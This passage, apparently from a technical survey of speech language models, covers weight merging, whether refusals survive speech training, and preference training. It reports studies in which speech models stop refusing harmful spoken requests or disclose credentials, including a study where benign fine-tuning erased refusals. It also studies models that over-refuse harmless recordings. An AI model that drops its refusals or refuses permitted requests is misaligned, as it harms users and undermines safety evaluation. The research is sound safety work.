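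A different kind of merge adds the ability to follow instructions after speech training. A developer takes a base text model and trains it on speech. The weights of the base model and of its official chat version are both public, so the developer can subtract one from the other and add the difference to the speech model:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ (θ_speech − θ_base) + (θ_chat − θ_base).

The outer terms add up to θ_chat, so the result is the finished chat model plus a speech change learned on the base model. *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026), which proposes this recipe, warns that speech training must start from the base model. A likely reason is that training a chat model on plain speech data also teaches it to stop behaving like an assistant, and the speech change would then include that loss, whereas a base model has no assistant behaviour to lose. The paper adds that how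 well the merge works depends on how close the speech model stays to the base model.

The technique comes from adapting chat models to new languages, where results have been mixed. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), an 8-billion-weight model made this way scored 3.18% higher on a Cantonese benchmark than the official chat model used to calculate the weight difference, while a 30-billion-weight model scored 2.55% lower.

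In *TASTE2*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took only the largest 30% of the weight differences between the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B, added them at half strength to the speech-trained backbone, and then fine-tuned the result on dialogue. The merged model scored 56.3% on Llama Questions, compared with 53.0% without merging and 57.3% for the original chat model working in text. If the test contained the usual 300 questions, the merged model answered about ten more correctly than the unmerged one and three fewer than the text model. That is promising, but such a small difference on one set of short factual questions can't establish that merging helped, and the test doesn't measure how well the model follows exact instructions or handles long conversations.

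Merging can also serve purposes unrelated to the original text model. The final weights in *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) are a weighted average of three versions from late in training. The versions from two rounds of supervised fine-tuning contribute 5/11 each, and the version after preference training contributes 1/11. This may balance what the model learned in those stages, but averaging is unlikely to restore text ability that all three versions have lost.

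## Keeping refusals and other safety behaviour

A speech model can keep most of its reasoning ability and still answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Refusals and knowledge disappear at different rates, and whether the user types or speaks affects refusals much more than knowledge.

The table shows the percentage of AdvBench's harmful requests that each model refused in tests by Wang and colleagues, and each model's accuracy on spoken MMSU questions. Guessing scores about 25% on MMSU.

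| Speech model | Text model used for comparison, typed | Speech model, typed | Speech model, spoken | Spoken MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 96.54 | 98.46 | 11.35 | 25.93 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 95.39 | 92.88 | 57.50 | 24.27 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 99.80 | 96.73 | 96.73 | 35.72 |
| Freeze-Omni | 98.27 | not run | 97.30 | 28.14 |
| MiniCPM | 98.85 | 98.84 | 97.69 | 54.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.85 | 99.80 | 99.80 | 61.51 |

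With typed requests, speech training reduced refusals much less than knowledge. Mini-Omni2 answered half as many factual questions correctly as its original text model (11.4% versus 22.3%), but its refusal rate was only 2.5 points lower. One reason may be that refusing a blunt request takes little ability, since the model only has to detect a dangerous topic and begin with a stock phrase. Even the original text model, which barely beats guessing on typed MMSU, refuses 95% of AdvBench requests. A refusal rate near 100% on blunt requests is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles subtler ones.

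LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni both score close to chance on spoken MMSU, but LLaMA-Omni refuses 11% of harmful spoken requests and Freeze-Omni refuses 97%. So a model can understand speech poorly and still refuse harmful requests, although poor understanding may explain part of LLaMA-Omni's low refusal rate. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) also found that LLaMA-Omni refused almost no harmful spoken requests. Speech training in which every spoken request gets a helpful answer could cause this by teaching the model to comply with speech in particular, but neither study tested that explanation.

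### Typed and spoken safety in newer models

More recent models usually refuse harmful spoken requests about as often as typed ones. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same harmful requests as text and as clear synthetic speech. They also tested whether the models would protect credentials, such as card numbers and passwords, when a user asked them to repeat, format, check or save one. The refusal percentages below are for English, and the credential percentages combine English and Chinese.

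| Model | Harmful requests refused, typed | Harmful requests refused, spoken | Credentials disclosed, typed | Credentials disclosed, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 66.8 | 62.9 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 81.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 72.6 | 69.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 68.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 23.9 | 77.7 |

None of these models' refusal rates fell by more than one percentage point when the request was spoken, and Gemini-3-Pro's rose by almost ten. Adding speech therefore doesn't inevitably cause the near-total failure seen in LLaMA-Omni.

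Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that safeguards for credentials often weaken in speech. This holds for the two Gemini models, but the three open models disclosed slightly less when they heard the request than when they read it. Some disclosures may not be failures, since a user who asks an assistant to format an account number probably wants to see the number. The study doesn't include the original text models, so it measures the difference in safety between text and speech, but not how much speech training weakened safety.

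A second part of VoxSafeBench covers risks that only the sound reveals. For example, a child asks how to drill holes in a wall. When the researchers added a written note that the speaker was a child, the safest of three text models took the child into account in 92.5% of cases. When speech models had to recognise the child from the voice, Gemini-3-Flash did so in 49.3% of cases, Gemini-3-Pro in 39.5% and GPT-4o-Audio in none. Besides keeping the text model's judgement, a speech model must therefore detect that the voice is a child's and connect it with the danger of children using power tools.

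Other evaluations find a larger disadvantage for speech. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests assistants for wearable cameras by giving them a video and a typed or spoken question. Every model except Qwen2.5-Omni-7B showed a better understanding of safety when the question was typed. Judging the risk in a scene is harder than recognising an openly harmful request, which may be why this test shows a gap that VoxSafeBench's refusal scores don't.

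Tests that use synthetic English speech may also make models look safer than they are. For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to record harmful and stereotyped statements in five languages. Across eight models, 5.1% of responses in English were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other languages. The models also behaved worse when the harmful content was spoken than when it was written. However, every written request came with a recording of silence or noise, and every spoken one came with a short typed question, so this isn't quite a comparison of speech with typing.

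Developers publish little that would let outsiders check these differences. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the model cards, technical reports and papers for 38 speech models. Only 11 of the releases documented a safety evaluation and the languages it covered, and only three of those evaluations covered any language besides English.

### When harmless training weakens refusals

Further fine-tuning can make a finished speech model stop refusing harmful requests, even if the new data are harmless. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless spoken material, including factual questions in many accents, multiple-choice questions, and reasoning about dialogue. They froze the audio encoders and trained only LoRA adapters on the backbones.

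The researchers then read AdvBench requests to the models and used a classifier to decide whether each answer was harmful. Unlike counting refusals, this doesn't penalise a model for a confused but harmless reply. Before fine-tuning, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.2% and 7.7% of the requests. Afterwards, the highest rate was 87%.

That case used specially selected harmless examples, but random samples often did damage too. After training on random samples of the spoken factual questions, Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to 14–25% of requests, up from 7.7%, and Qwen2.5-Omni to 5–12%, up from 0.2%. Kimi-Audio's rate rose from 4.6% to 33% with the largest sample but fell slightly with a smaller one. A person reading through the data would not have found the most damaging examples, because they looked as harmless as the rest.

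Roh and colleagues argue that the models lost their refusals without losing much general ability. Their evidence, a spoken reasoning test, supports this best for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose score stayed at about 60% (a gain of 0.7 points) while its harmful answers rose from almost none to 30%. The test's questions have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. Kimi-Audio fell from 63.7% to 58.4%, losing more than a third of its margin over guessing. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 52.5% before the training and 48.5% after it, both close to guessing, so the test can't show whether it lost general ability.

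Two of the models differed in whether training on recordings or transcripts led to more harmful answers. The researchers trained Audio Flamingo 3 on one set of questions as recordings and, separately, as transcripts. The recordings raised its rate of harmful answers to 20.2%, while the transcripts lowered it to 2.1%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on transcripts (16.4%) than on recordings (9.4%). The researchers attribute this difference to the models' connectors. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses audio into a region of the backbone's input space far from ordinary text, so training on audio can disturb refusals that text training leaves intact. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech and text lie closer together.

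This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from two models. Comparisons of the three models' overall vulnerability are even less certain, because the team used a learning rate ten times as high for Kimi-Audio as for Audio Flamingo 3.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Roh and colleagues compared hidden states for requests the original model had refused with those for requests it had answered, and took the average difference as a direction associated with refusal. In the original models, harmful requests produced a strong signal along this direction in the last layers of the backbone, but this signal collapsed after audio fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that the models still detect harm but no longer act on it. However, the original Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one of the 520 requests, so its comparison relies on a single example of an answered request.

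The remedies provide better evidence that the models could still recognise harmful requests. A short written instruction to refuse such requests cut harmful answers on AdvBench to below 1% in badly affected versions of all three models. The models might instead have started refusing everything, and the published results for this remedy don't rule that out because they cover only harmful requests. On SafetyBench, a second and broader set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-Omni still gave harmful answers 5.9% of the time with the instruction, compared with 3.4% before fine-tuning.

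The team also tried to make the training data safer by leaving out harmless examples whose internal representations were close to those of harmful requests. Audio Flamingo 3 then gave fewer harmful answers than before fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons. The method also worked in most cases for Kimi-Audio when the researchers measured closeness by the words. It failed for Qwen2.5-Omni, which gave more harmful answers in 11 of 12 comparisons.

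Training on dialogue examples with written-out reasoning changed the AdvBench rate by less than one point in both models tested. In some answers after this training, the model began to comply and then corrected itself while reasoning.

### Refusing by accident and refusing too much

A high refusal score can come from a model that hasn't understood the question. Suppose that a model understands a share u of spoken requests. It refuses a share r of the harmful requests it understands and a share r₀ of the harmless ones. When it doesn't understand, it says something like "Sorry, I can't help with that" with probability m. Its refusal rates are then

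harmful requests: H = u r + (1 − u) m
harmless requests: B = u r₀ + (1 − u) m.

Take a model that understands half of what it hears, with r = 0.9 and r₀ = 0.1. If it apologises whenever it is confused, it refuses 95% of harmful requests and looks very safe, but it also refuses 55% of harmless ones. If it guesses at an answer instead, the figures are 45% and 5%. Its judgement of the requests it understands is the same in both cases. Subtracting the two rates removes the effect of the apologies:

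H − B = u (r − r₀).

This works only if the model understands both sets of requests equally well, so the harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones in length, vocabulary and recording quality. Because AdvBench has no harmless requests, Freeze-Omni's 97.30% could include refusals of both kinds.

*RedVox* uses another language model to judge whether each reply relates to the request, and classes a harmless reply to a misunderstood request as "safe by accident". GPT-realtime-2 was the safest of the eight models overall, but 9.9% of its responses were safe only in this sense. Better speech recognition could make some of those responses harmful if the model's refusals aren't reliable.

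To measure the opposite error, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *AOR-Bench*, created 500 recordings in which someone says something that sounds dangerous but is harmless in context. The background might be a sports match, a video game or an emergency response. The same speech without the background serves as the harmful version. They combine the two refusal rates, written as fractions, into a balanced score,

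2H(1 − B) / (H + 1 − B).

The paper gives B and the balanced score for each model, from which H follows. In percent, this gives:

| Model | Harmless recordings refused (B) | Harmful recordings refused (H) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8 | 83.4 | 65.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.0 | 90.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 48.8 | 68.8 | 20.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 66.2 | 82.6 | 16.4 |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 20.2 | 26.0 | 5.8 |

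Qwen2-Audio and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite refuse almost the same share of harmful recordings, but Gemini refuses nearly four times as many harmless ones. GPT-Audio-Mini refuses few harmless recordings in this test, mostly because it refuses few recordings of any kind.

Qwen2-Audio's good result may be partly accidental, since a model that can't make out the words over the background noise will also refuse less. Still, every model refused fewer harmless recordings when Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background. The models could often judge the situation correctly with that description, so much of the over-refusal comes from failing to use the background sound.

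Instructions can change how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. A system prompt that stressed safety generally raised refusals of harmless recordings, in some cases to 100%. The written instruction that worked for Roh and colleagues is therefore worth testing on harmless requests before anyone relies on it. Asking the model to reason about the background and the speaker's intent lowered refusals of harmless recordings, from 43% to 18% for GPT-Audio. The results for this prompt don't include harmful recordings, so they don't show whether it also made the model too permissive.

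### What each training method does for refusals

A properly frozen backbone refuses typed requests as it did before speech training. In tests, models with frozen backbones also refused spoken requests at fairly high rates. Freeze-Omni refused 97.30% of them, one percentage point less than its backbone did when the same requests were typed. DeSTA2.5-Audio, whose frozen backbone also receives a transcript, refused 87% in Foo and Lee's test. Foo and Lee's experiments on five models suggest that refusing spoken requests depends mainly on the middle and later layers of the text backbone, which is an argument for not training those layers. But neither Freeze-Omni nor DeSTA2.5-Audio has a matched version with a trainable backbone, so the benefit of freezing for spoken refusals is an inference.

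LoRA does not reliably protect refusals. Roh and colleagues trained LoRA corrections with ranks of only 8 and 16, and some runs still damaged refusals severely. They did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so LoRA may still be safer. Switching the correction off protects refusals only for typed requests, because spoken requests usually need the correction.

The case for replaying refusals is mostly inferred. The replay experiments described earlier measured knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and good results on those don't guarantee that refusals survive. Ordinary conversations contain few refusals. If the original model refuses one request in 200, a random replay sample of 1,000 contains only about five refusals. A developer can add more by giving the original model harmful requests and storing its replies, along with its normal answers to harmless requests that sound similar.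 Typed replay alone may not be enough, because LLaMA-Omni still refused harmful typed requests but failed with spoken ones.

Refusals have been measured after training on self-generated targets, but the test was too easy to separate the methods. Before further training, Qwen2.5-Omni refused 519 of the 520 spoken AdvBench requests. After Wang and colleagues trained it on spoken questions with the dataset's answers, it refused 513. With answers written by the text model, it refused 516, and adding typed examples didn't change that number. A difference of three requests is too small to show that the text model's answers preserve refusals better. They probably help when the training requests include some that the text model would refuse, because the speech model is then trained to give the same refusals to speech. Preference training can also reward appropriate refusals, with a penalty to keep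 the model close to its reference model.

Training on spoken safety examples has more direct support. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) describes a method that uses a small audio dataset to separate a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests. The method made three generations of Qwen audio models significantly safer and raised the rate of wrongly refused requests by only 0.88% on average. Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni also kept their ability to chat in speech.

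The harmless examples in such a dataset matter as much as the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training in text models also ties refusals to innocent wording that happens to occur in harmful requests. A speech model could plausibly learn to associate refusals with a voice in the same way. If one synthetic voice reads all the harmful requests and other voices read the harmless ones, the model can lower its loss by refusing any request in that voice. Using the same speakers and recording conditions for both kinds of request removes this shortcut.

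Self-generated targets could also teach a model to respond to risks that only the sound reveals, if the description given to the original text model includes a note such as "the speaker is a child". A text model achieved 92.5% with such notes, which suggests that most of the targets would be appropriate, though VoxSafeBench did not train a speech model this way. The data would also need the same questions in adult voices with ordinary answers, or the model might learn to give adults the answers meant for children, such as telling them to find a grown-up before using a power drill.

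## Preserving text ability during preference and reinforcement training

Preference training can also damage text ability, and because it usually comes last, no later stage repairs the damage. Some qualities that people prefer in spoken answers can make written answers worse. A listener wants two or three plain sentences, while someone who types a request for a project plan may want twelve numbered steps. If the reward favours brevity and the model learns to be brief in weights that also process typed requests, its written answers may leave out steps the reader needs.

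The *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based only on the length of a model's reasoning. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, StepFun's speech model received a reward of 1 if its reasoning before the answer was neither empty nor too long, and 0 otherwise. Short, wrong reasoning therefore received the same reward as short, correct reasoning. In the next stage, a separate reward model scored the quality of responses.

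Most of the evidence is recent. The survey *WavChat* (2024) called preference training of spoken dialogue models "virtually absent".

### Two ways to train on preferences

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a reward r scores them. Developers commonly maximise

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[D_KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

where x is a prompt from the training set, y an answer that the current model π_θ writes, and π_ref a fixed reference model. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

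Several recent speech models are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares answers to the same prompt. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents to complete tasks with software tools, samples four whole conversations for each task. A conversation with reward R gets the score (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. Training makes the model's choices in above-average conversations more likely and its choices in below-average conversations less likely. If all four conversations get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

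Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only pairs of answers, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. *FlexSpeech* (2025), a speech synthesis paper, explains that DPO comes from the same penalised objective. The best possible model for that objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Z is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves a loss that needs no reward model:

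L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)))].

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The DPO loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. If training makes the preferred answer half as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls even though both have become less likely. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which nobody has judged. DPO can therefore change a model's behaviour considerably even though it uses a reference model.

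### Why typed prompts need their own penalty

Both expectations in J are taken over the training prompts. If all of these are spoken, the penalty directly limits how much the model's answers to spoken prompts can change, but it affects answers to typed prompts only through the shared weights.

Suppose a model answers every prompt either briefly or in full. It answers spoken questions briefly 50% of the time and typed questions 10% of the time. Training can change one shared weight, which adds d to the log-odds of a brief answer for both kinds of question. A brief spoken answer earns a reward of 1, a full one earns 0, and β is 0.5.

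When training includes only the spoken question, the objective is highest at d = 1/β = 2, which multiplies the odds of a brief answer by about 7.4. The table also shows the best result when the two questions appear equally often and the penalty covers both.

| Training prompts | What earns a reward | Brief answers, spoken | Brief answers, typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 10% |
| Spoken | Brief spoken answers | 88% | 45% |
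| Spoken and typed | Brief spoken answers | 74% | 24% |
| Spoken and typed | Brief spoken answers and full typed ones | 63% | 16% |

After training on the spoken question alone, the model has moved further from the reference on the typed question (a divergence of 0.41) than on the spoken one (0.33), but the objective includes only the spoken divergence. Adding typed prompts protects typed answers, and rewarding full typed answers protects them more, though spoken answers become somewhat less brief. A real model has billions of weights and can learn to answer typed and spoken prompts differently, so the trade-off need not be this severe. But training without typed prompts does little to teach it that difference.

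A penalty on text tokens doesn't solve this problem. *ParaS2S* (2025), which trains a model to respond to a speaker's tone, applies the penalty to both the text and audio tokens of each answer, but its prompts are spoken.

### Which model to use as the reference

The reference model is usually a copy of the speech model from just before preference training, as in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). It can supply a probability for every text and speech token, but earlier training stages may have weakened its text abilities. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, had already lost 11.5 points on typed instruction following in tests by Wang and colleagues, so a penalty for moving away from it would help prevent further loss but would also hinder recovery.

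The original text model is a better reference for typed prompts, because the penalty then pulls the speech model back towards its behaviour before any speech training. The original model can't be the reference for speech tokens, because they aren't in its vocabulary. It effectively gives them a probability of zero, so the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the speech model gives one a nonzero probability. For spoken prompts, the original model also needs a transcript.

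A developer can therefore use different references for different tokens. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* does this with one base model in two modes. The base model's text-only predictions are the reference for the student's text tokens, and its predictions when answering in text and speech together are the reference for all other tokens. The method compares text predictions only within the text vocabulary, so the text reference doesn't affect how often the student switches to speech. Replacing the text-only mode with the original text model would extend the method to forgetting from earlier training, at least for typed prompts.

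If the backbone stayed frozen until preference training, the choice hardly matters for typed prompts, because the speech model and the original text model still have the same backbone weights.

### Replaying preference pairs and mixing rewards

Replay can use preference pairs as well as ordinary answers. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) does this for a text model. Its DPO data include pairs from the new task and pairs of answers that the model wrote to prompts from its earlier training set. The latter pairs are meant to prevent forgetting and protect general ability.

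For a speech model, the replayed pairs would have typed prompts and written answers. In the engagement study, a reward model trained on the new task's pairs also ranked the answers to old prompts, so the replay may have partly spread the new preference to those answers. Similarly, using a judge trained to prefer short spoken replies to rank typed answers would teach a speech model to shorten them. Typed pairs should be ranked by their own standard, such as a program that checks exact length and format, or a judge that rewards completeness.

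Many developers also combine several rewards into one. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* uses rewards for meaning, audio quality and consistent emotion. A content reward makes it harder for a model to score well with a pleasant but empty reply. But in a plain weighted sum, a large gain in naturalness can outweigh a small loss of accuracy. Rewards for spoken answers also don't measure the quality of typed answers.

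Conversely, training on text alone can weaken perception. To counter this, *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* added a further training stage with a reduced amount of audio and video, which maintained perception and kept most of the gains in reasoning.

### Moshi before and after DPO

Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, applied DPO to Moshi, which listens and speaks at the same time. They let people talk freely with the model, transcribed the conversations and discarded the users' audio. A language model then found bad replies and wrote better ones, and a synthesiser turned the conversations back into speech. Some preference pairs corrected the content of a reply, while others corrected its timing because Moshi had interrupted the user or stayed silent.

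The table gives average accuracy on three sets of spoken questions and accuracy on two safety tests. XSTest measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones.

| Training pairs | Spoken questions | ALERT | XSTest | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 80.0% | 61.8% | 20.8 |
| Content problems only | 36.7% | 79.9% | 55.4% | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 37.2% | 83.1% | 57.1% | 26.1 |
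| Silence only | 39.4% | 84.5% | 69.8% | 88.5 |
| Final mixture | 39.2% | 85.3% | 70.4% | 51.4 |

The final mixture improved both knowledge and safety scores. Pairs that taught Moshi to reply instead of staying silent helped more than pairs that corrected what it said, although there were more than twice as many of them. Part of the gain may come from longer replies, which have more chances to contain the right answer. Training on the content pairs alone lowered XSTest accuracy by 6.4 points, so better-written replies don't necessarily make a model safer.

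These results come from applying DPO to text tokens only. When Wu and colleagues included the audio tokens in the DPO loss, accuracy on questions fell to about 35% and average safety to about 70%, slightly below Moshi before DPO. They also gave Moshi's 7-billion-weight main network a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹, 200 times lower than that of the small network that produces its audio tokens. This low rate may have limited forgetting, but they didn't test that.

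DPO closed only a small part of the gap between Moshi and Helium, its original text model. Moshi's TriviaQA score rose from 22.1% to 25.4% on spoken questions, while Helium scored 56.4% on typed ones. Because Moshi's tests were spoken, they don't show whether DPO changed its remaining text ability. Human raters preferred the DPO-trained model in conversations of about 30 seconds, but longer conversations brought trade-offs between engagement, relevance and coherence.

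### DPO and GRPO on the same models

*WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on two speech models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio. The training set had 13,500 spoken requests covering knowledge, reasoning, safety and expressive speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reward for GRPO by evaluating the audio of the models' replies, with β set to 0.01. The first score below is an average over five sets of spoken questions. All scores are percentages except speaking style, which a judge graded.

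| Model and training | Spoken questions | Instruction following | Harmful requests refused | Speaking style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-Audio, before | 55.0 | 26.2 | 94.1 | 2.55 |
| Supervised | 50.7 | 28.4 | 99.2 | 2.59 |
| DPO, all tokens | 35.1 | 22.6 | 65.0 | 1.22 |
| DPO, text tokens | 54.4 | 32.8 | 71.3 | 2.56 |
| GRPO, all tokens | 55.4 | 29.4 | 96.3 | 2.43 |
| GRPO, text tokens | 56.2 | 30.2 | 96.3 | 2.56 |
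| Supervised, then GRPO | 47.4 | 25.5 | 98.8 | – |
| Supervised and GRPO together | 57.6 | 32.5 | 97.1 | 2.91 |
| Kimi-Audio, before | 69.1 | 61.1 | 100.0 | 2.56 |
| Supervised | 64.9 | 64.5 | 100.0 | 2.71 |
| DPO, all tokens | 61.8 | 58.4 | 88.5 | 1.70 |
| GRPO, all tokens | 69.2 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 2.65 |
| Supervised and GRPO together | 70.8 | 66.8 | 99.5 | 2.90 |

DPO on text tokens gave VITA-Audio its best instruction-following score, but its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 22.8 points. A developer who tested only instruction following would have chosen the version with the second-worst refusal rate. The harmful-request test detects refusals by matching stock phrases, so some of the drop could come from refusals that were worded differently, but a drop this large needs a closer check.

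Applying DPO to every token did much more harm. Chen and colleagues argue that one judgement of a whole reply gives very little information about each of its many speech tokens, so the updates to them are mostly noise. Because speech and text share weights, the noise can affect both.

Their best method combines the two kinds of training in one loss:

L = (1 − λ) L_supervised + λ L_GRPO, with λ at most 0.8.

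The supervised part covers all tokens and keeps the voice stable, while the GRPO part covers only text tokens. λ rises when at least one sampled reply is acceptable and the replies differ clearly in quality, because the reward is informative only then. The order of training also matters. VITA-Audio scored 47.4% on spoken questions after supervised training followed by GRPO, even lower than after supervised training alone.

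### A preference for spoken style

In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer short, conversational answers over written-style ones. They had kept the backbone frozen until then, so their reference model had lost no text ability. They combined DPO with ordinary training on the preferred answers.

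On tasks graded by written-text standards, the score fell from 3.97 to 3.78 out of 5 when training changed only the normalisation weights and the attention weights that determine which parts of the input the model attends to. There were only 36 tasks, so this drop could be chance, though it is in the expected direction. Changing the top four layers instead lowered the score to 3.61.

The system prompt shortened answers much more than training did. Without a prompt, the trained model wrote 302 words per answer, compared with 326 before training. With a prompt asking for spoken style, the original model wrote 66 words and the trained one 78. But the prompt alone raised the spoken-style score only from 2.91 to 2.94, while the prompt and training together raised it to 3.44. Tying the spoken style to a prompt that the developer leaves out for typed requests is therefore a promising way to keep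 full written answers.

### Missing measurements

The *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* gives no scores from before and after the model's three stages of reinforcement learning, and no typed benchmark or refusal scores for the finished model. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO made the outputs of two Granite Speech models more similar to reference answers on speech tasks, but those gains don't show how the training affected typed conversation.

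The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* compare finished models, so their comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. The Qwen3.5-Omni team nevertheless attributes better instruction following to reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation.

### Whether learning from its own answers helps a model remember

Evidence from text models suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised training or GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. GRPO hardly changed scores on unrelated tests of knowledge, instruction following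 and coding, while supervised training lowered them substantially.

They attribute this to GRPO being on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in its usual style 30% of the time, a correct answer in another style 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers produces a model that is always right and uses the two styles 75% and 25% of the time, with a divergence of 0.92 from the original. Supervised training on answers in the rarer style produces a model that is also always right but uses only that style, with a larger divergence of 2.30.

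Shenfeld and colleagues found that the trained model's divergence from the original on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor of forgetting, which fits the finding that LoRA's small corrections can still cause severe forgetting. In the image experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's existing predictions. This supports training on answers the original model would write.

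Other researchers agree on the effect but not on its cause. Shenfeld and colleagues report that a concurrent study by Lai and colleagues attributes it to learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld's team tested this explanation by training a model only on its own correct answers, which preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. An offline method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. This is good evidence for the on-policy explanation, though it comes from one task, and the study covers only models of moderate size.

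*WavAlign* comes close to testing the idea on speech. Supervised training lowered accuracy on spoken questions by more than four points in both models, while GRPO on all tokens left it almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues also found that supervised training changed token probabilities much more. But they didn't control for how well each model had learned the new skills, and their training data covered some of the abilities they tested. *X-OPD* did measure typed ability, and found much less loss with on-policy training than with fixed answers. However, the training signal came from a text model, which may explain part of the benefit. Apparently nobody has yet compared reward-based and supervised training of a speech model at equal speech quality, with typed tests before and after.

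The result may not apply to speech, for two reasons. First, the text experiments used typed prompts for both old and new tasks. A speech model's answers to typed prompts could drift even if its answers to spoken ones barely change, as in the two-question example. Second, rewarding correct chemistry answers doesn't conflict with following instructions, but rewarding brevity conflicts directly with thoroughness. On-policy training may find the brief model closest to the original, but its answers would still be less thorough than the original's.
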